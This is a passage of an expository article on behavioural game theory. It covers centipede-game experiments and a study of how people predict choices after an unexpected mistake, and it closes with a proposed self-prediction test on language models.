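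This would explain how both stopping rates can be rational, but not why the expectations differed. Levitt and colleagues matched the earlier field experiment as closely as they could, except that their pairs also played the race games together. The order of the games doesn't explain the result, since only 1.9% of first movers stopped among the pairs that played the centipede game first. The researchers suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for instance by agreeing on a draw or splitting prize money in advance. One Grandmaster explained his choice by saying of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue."

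Some players were generous even at the last move, when they had no later move by the other player to predict. Of those who reached move 6, 37% passed, giving up \$64 so that player 1 would get \$256 instead of \$32. The chance of meeting such a player makes it profitable for a selfish player to pass earlier. If a fraction $a$ of second movers always pass and the rest stop at move 2, a player 1 who always passes expects $2(1-a) + 256a$ dollars. This exceeds the \$4 from stopping at move 1 when $a$ is above 1/127, which is less than 1%.

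In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked participants how they valued the outcomes, what they thought others would do, and what they thought others believed. Selfish participants passed early in the centipede game because they correctly expected altruistic opponents to pass back.

A player may pass out of kindness, because they correctly expect the other player to be kind, because they fail to reason backwards, or by mistake. Player 2 cannot tell which, and the experimenter usually can't either. Passing is also hardly unexpected when 96% of first movers do it, even though backward induction places it off the path. The centipede experiments therefore show that people often depart from backward induction, but not much about what people believe after a move they had thought would not happen.

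### An experiment in which a mistake is plainly a mistake

Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) studied that question in *Off-Path Beliefs* by removing the opponent. They recruited 450 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Half made choices about their own money, and the other half predicted those choices.

The people in the first group saw a box with two balls, each labelled with a sum of money, and chose one ball. The lower sum was 45p, 95p or £1.35, and the higher sum was 10p, 60p or £1.20 more, which made nine possible boxes. Participants played one round with each box, then 27 rounds in which they first chose between two boxes and then picked a ball from the chosen box. At the end, the computer drew one round at random and paid out the sum on the ball chosen in that round.

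Suppose one box holds balls worth £1.35 and £1.45, and the other holds balls worth 95p and £1.05. Someone who wants the most money should choose the first box and then the £1.45 ball. Choosing the second box is an off-path move, which Gonçalves and colleagues define as choosing the box whose better ball pays less. No one else gains from this choice, so kindness cannot explain it. The participant must still choose between 95p and £1.05, and may or may not take the larger amount.

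The second group read the same instructions and stated how likely a member of the first group was to choose each ball or box. In the two-step rounds, they first gave a probability for each box. Then, for each box, they supposed they had been matched with somebody who had chosen it and gave probabilities for the two balls inside. They had to answer for both boxes, even if they had just said nobody would choose one of them.

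A bonus of £3 rewarded accuracy. The computer drew two random numbers between 0 and 100, and the participant won if at least one of them was smaller than the percentage they had given to the choice the other person really made. Someone who thinks an option has probability $q$ and reports $p$ wins with probability

$$q\,[1-(1-p)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-p^2],$$

which is highest at $p = q$. Honest answers therefore give the best chance of the bonus.

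### What the wrong box reveals

Mistakes were rare. People took the lower sum in 2.37% of the single choices and chose the worse box in 5.73% of the two-step rounds. The second group expected more mistakes of both kinds, with averages of 14.17% and 16.96%. They also overestimated how much the sums at stake mattered. For each extra pound of difference between the two balls, actual mistakes fell by about 2 percentage points and expected mistakes by about 10.

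The main comparison concerns the choice of a ball. The regression estimates in the paper imply these rates of choosing the lower sum:

| | Actual mistakes | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Single choice, no earlier step** | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| **After choosing the better box** | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| **After choosing the worse box** | 12.7% | 18.5% |

People who had just chosen the worse box were more than five times as likely to choose the lower sum as people facing a single choice. The increase was 10.3 percentage points, but this estimate is not very precise (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 16 points) because it rests on only about 340 choices of the worse box. The second group expected an increase of only 4.3 points. They still overestimated how often people would choose the lower sum after the worse box, but only because they overestimated mistakes everywhere.

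Later mistakes also rose with the cost of the first one. On the fitted line, choosing a box whose better ball paid 10p less raised later mistakes by about 2.5 points, and choosing one whose better ball paid £1 less raised them by about 23. Observers expected increases of 2 and 5 points. They seem to have had particular trouble judging what one mistake implies about the next. They were not simply insensitive to the details of the problem, since they had exaggerated the effect of money on single choices.

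Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between people. Most participants never chose the lower sum, while a few did so often. The share of single choices a person got wrong correlated at 0.64 with how often they chose the worse box, and at 0.71 with how often they chose the lower sum in the two-step rounds. People who make more mistakes therefore ended up with most of the worse boxes.

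Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of people are careful and slip 1% of the time, while 10% are careless and slip 20% of the time. Each person's slips are independent of one another. The overall slip rate is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2.9\%$. After one slip, the probability that the person is careless rises from 10% to $0.02/0.029$, or about 69%. The probability that they slip again is then about $0.69 \times 0.2 + 0.31 \times 0.01$, or 14%.

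The trembles in Selten's theory are also independent, but the theorist fixes how likely each one is, so seeing one does not change the forecast of the next. When people differ in how often they slip and an observer doesn't know how often a given person does, a slip is evidence that this person slips more often. The experiment supports Stalnaker's point that Bob may reasonably revise his opinion of Ann, but it doesn't show that he should revise it enough to stop. If Ann made a second mistake 12.7% of the time in the three-move game with equal payoffs, going on would earn Bob an average of $3 \times 0.873 \approx 2.6$, and stopping would earn him 1.

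### How much of the information people used

To measure the observers' reaction, Gonçalves and colleagues use a standard equation from research on how people update their beliefs. It is in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a mistake divided by the probability of no mistake:

$$\ln(\text{odds after the first step}) = \beta_0 \ln(\text{odds before}) + \beta_1 \ln(L).$$

$L$ is the factor by which learning which box somebody chose should change the odds, and the experimenters calculate it from the first group's choices. Under Bayes' rule, both coefficients are 1. The estimate for $\beta_0$ is 0.97, so people kept most of their initial opinion. The estimate for $\beta_1$ is 0.107, so beliefs moved only about one ninth as far as the choices warranted on this logarithmic scale. Estimated separately for the two kinds of first step, $\beta_1$ is about 0.37 after the better box and 0.09 after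 the worse one.

In the example with careful and careless people, one slip should multiply the odds of a second by about 5.5, raising its probability from 2.9% to 14%. An observer who gave this evidence about one ninth of its full weight would multiply the odds by only $5.5^{0.107} \approx 1.2$ and expect a second slip about 3.5% of the time.

The estimate compares the observers' beliefs with facts they were never told, namely how often people made mistakes and how much people differed. An observer who thought that everyone makes mistakes 14% of the time could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and learn nothing about a person from a mistake. The low coefficient may therefore reflect a wrong belief about how much people differ, rather than a failure to update correctly. In either case, the observers treated a costly mistake too much like an isolated accident.

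### People who call the move impossible

Of the 225 observers, 29 (13%) gave the worse box a probability of zero in every round that had one. Gonçalves and colleagues call them "perfection believers". They still had to say what someone who had chosen that box would do next, so they faced the zero-probability problem.

The perfection believers did answer, and their answers hardly changed. On average, they expected a mistake in 0.5% of single choices and in 0.4% of choices after the worse box. The paper's results for everyone, grouped by the average probability they gave to the worse box, show how unusual this was:

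| Average probability given to the worse box | Observers | Expected mistakes in single choices | Change after the worse box, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 0%** | 29 | 0.5% | −0.1 |
| **Up to 5%** | 23 | 2.2% | +0.9 |
| **5–10%** | 24 | 4.1% | +4.5 |
| **10–20%** | 60 | 9.9% | +4.2 |
| **20–30%** | 52 | 22.1% | +7.8 |
| **30–40%** | 24 | 30.6% | +6.3 |
| **Over 40%** | 13 | 42.2% | +3.2 |

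The observers in the second row predicted people's normal behavior well, but not their behavior after a surprise. They forecast a 2.2% mistake rate for single choices, and the actual rate was 2.4%. After someone chose the worse box, the observers expected a mistake rate of about 3%, but it was 12.7%.

The perfection believers' answers are close to what the textbook assumption implies, which is that a deviation is a mistake unlikely to recur. In lexicographic probability terms, their first distribution contains only people who choose the better box, and their second contains people who choose the worse box by accident but are otherwise perfect. They could also have reached the same answers by ignoring the deviation and asking only what people choose when offered 95p and £1.05, which is £1.05. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two ways of thinking, since both lead to an answer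 near zero.

It is also unclear whether people who reported zero thought the move was strictly impossible. Some may have rounded down a very small probability, and the observers who gave the worse box up to 5% answered in much the same way. A participant who really believed that nobody had chosen the box might also have expected that guess never to count towards the bonus, and so had little reason to think about it. Observers who took longer tended to expect more mistakes. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people may instinctively assume that others behave perfectly, and that working out when others go wrong takes more thought.

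Participants in an experiment by Christoph Becker and colleagues encountered an event they had not considered. They mostly assigned the new event some probability and kept the relative probabilities of everything else the same. The perfection believers, by contrast, could see the worse box from the start and ruled it out themselves. When they supposed that someone had chosen it, they did not reconsider what sort of person that might be.

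People who report probability zero for a move can still answer questions about what would follow it. This fits the view that a person can evaluate a position from a general rule about behaviour, without dividing by the probability of reaching it. But the answer may be wrong. Here, the rule "people take the larger sum" was correct in about 98% of single choices, but it was least reliable in the situation that the perfection believers had ruled out.

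### Predicting one's own deviation

All these forecasts are about strangers. The observers did not have to say what they themselves would do after a choice they were certain not to make. They do not know the stranger's character, so they may reasonably wonder what sort of person chose the worse box. An agent considering its own departure from a plan already knows a good deal about itself, including that it intends to follow the plan.

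The first group's choices contain an indirect hint about this. People chose the worse box more often when its lower ball paid more than the lower ball in the better box. Compare a box with 45p and £1.65 to one with 95p and £1.55. The second costs 10p at the top but loses less if the participant later picks the wrong ball. If that happens with probability $m$ in either box, the two are equally good when

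$$1.65 - 1.20m = 1.55 - 0.60m,$$

which gives $m = 1/6$. Gonçalves and colleagues think that some participants were protecting themselves against their own future mistakes, like the player in Selten's theory who hands over a choice because its own hand might tremble. But no box in the single choices had a mistake rate above 4.44%, so the average risk was too small to justify the precaution. These participants may have overestimated their own chance of a slip, or may have wanted to avoid the effort of paying attention. The choices alone don't show what they expected of themselves.

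A researcher could test such expectations more directly with a language model. They could first ask the model how likely it is to make a certain move, and what it would do next if it did. They could then write that move into the record of a fresh game, let the model continue, and compare its actual choice with its forecast. The test works even for a move the model never makes on its own. Kang's experiments with Qwen models do not include this test.

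A model that finds a blunder inserted into the record under its own name might treat it as an isolated slip and play well afterwards, or it might take the blunder as a sign that it is supposed to be playing a careless character, and blunder again. A correct forecast would show that the model can predict its behaviour after the inserted move, but it would not show what the model would have done if it had chosen the move itself, since whatever led it to that choice could also have affected the next one.
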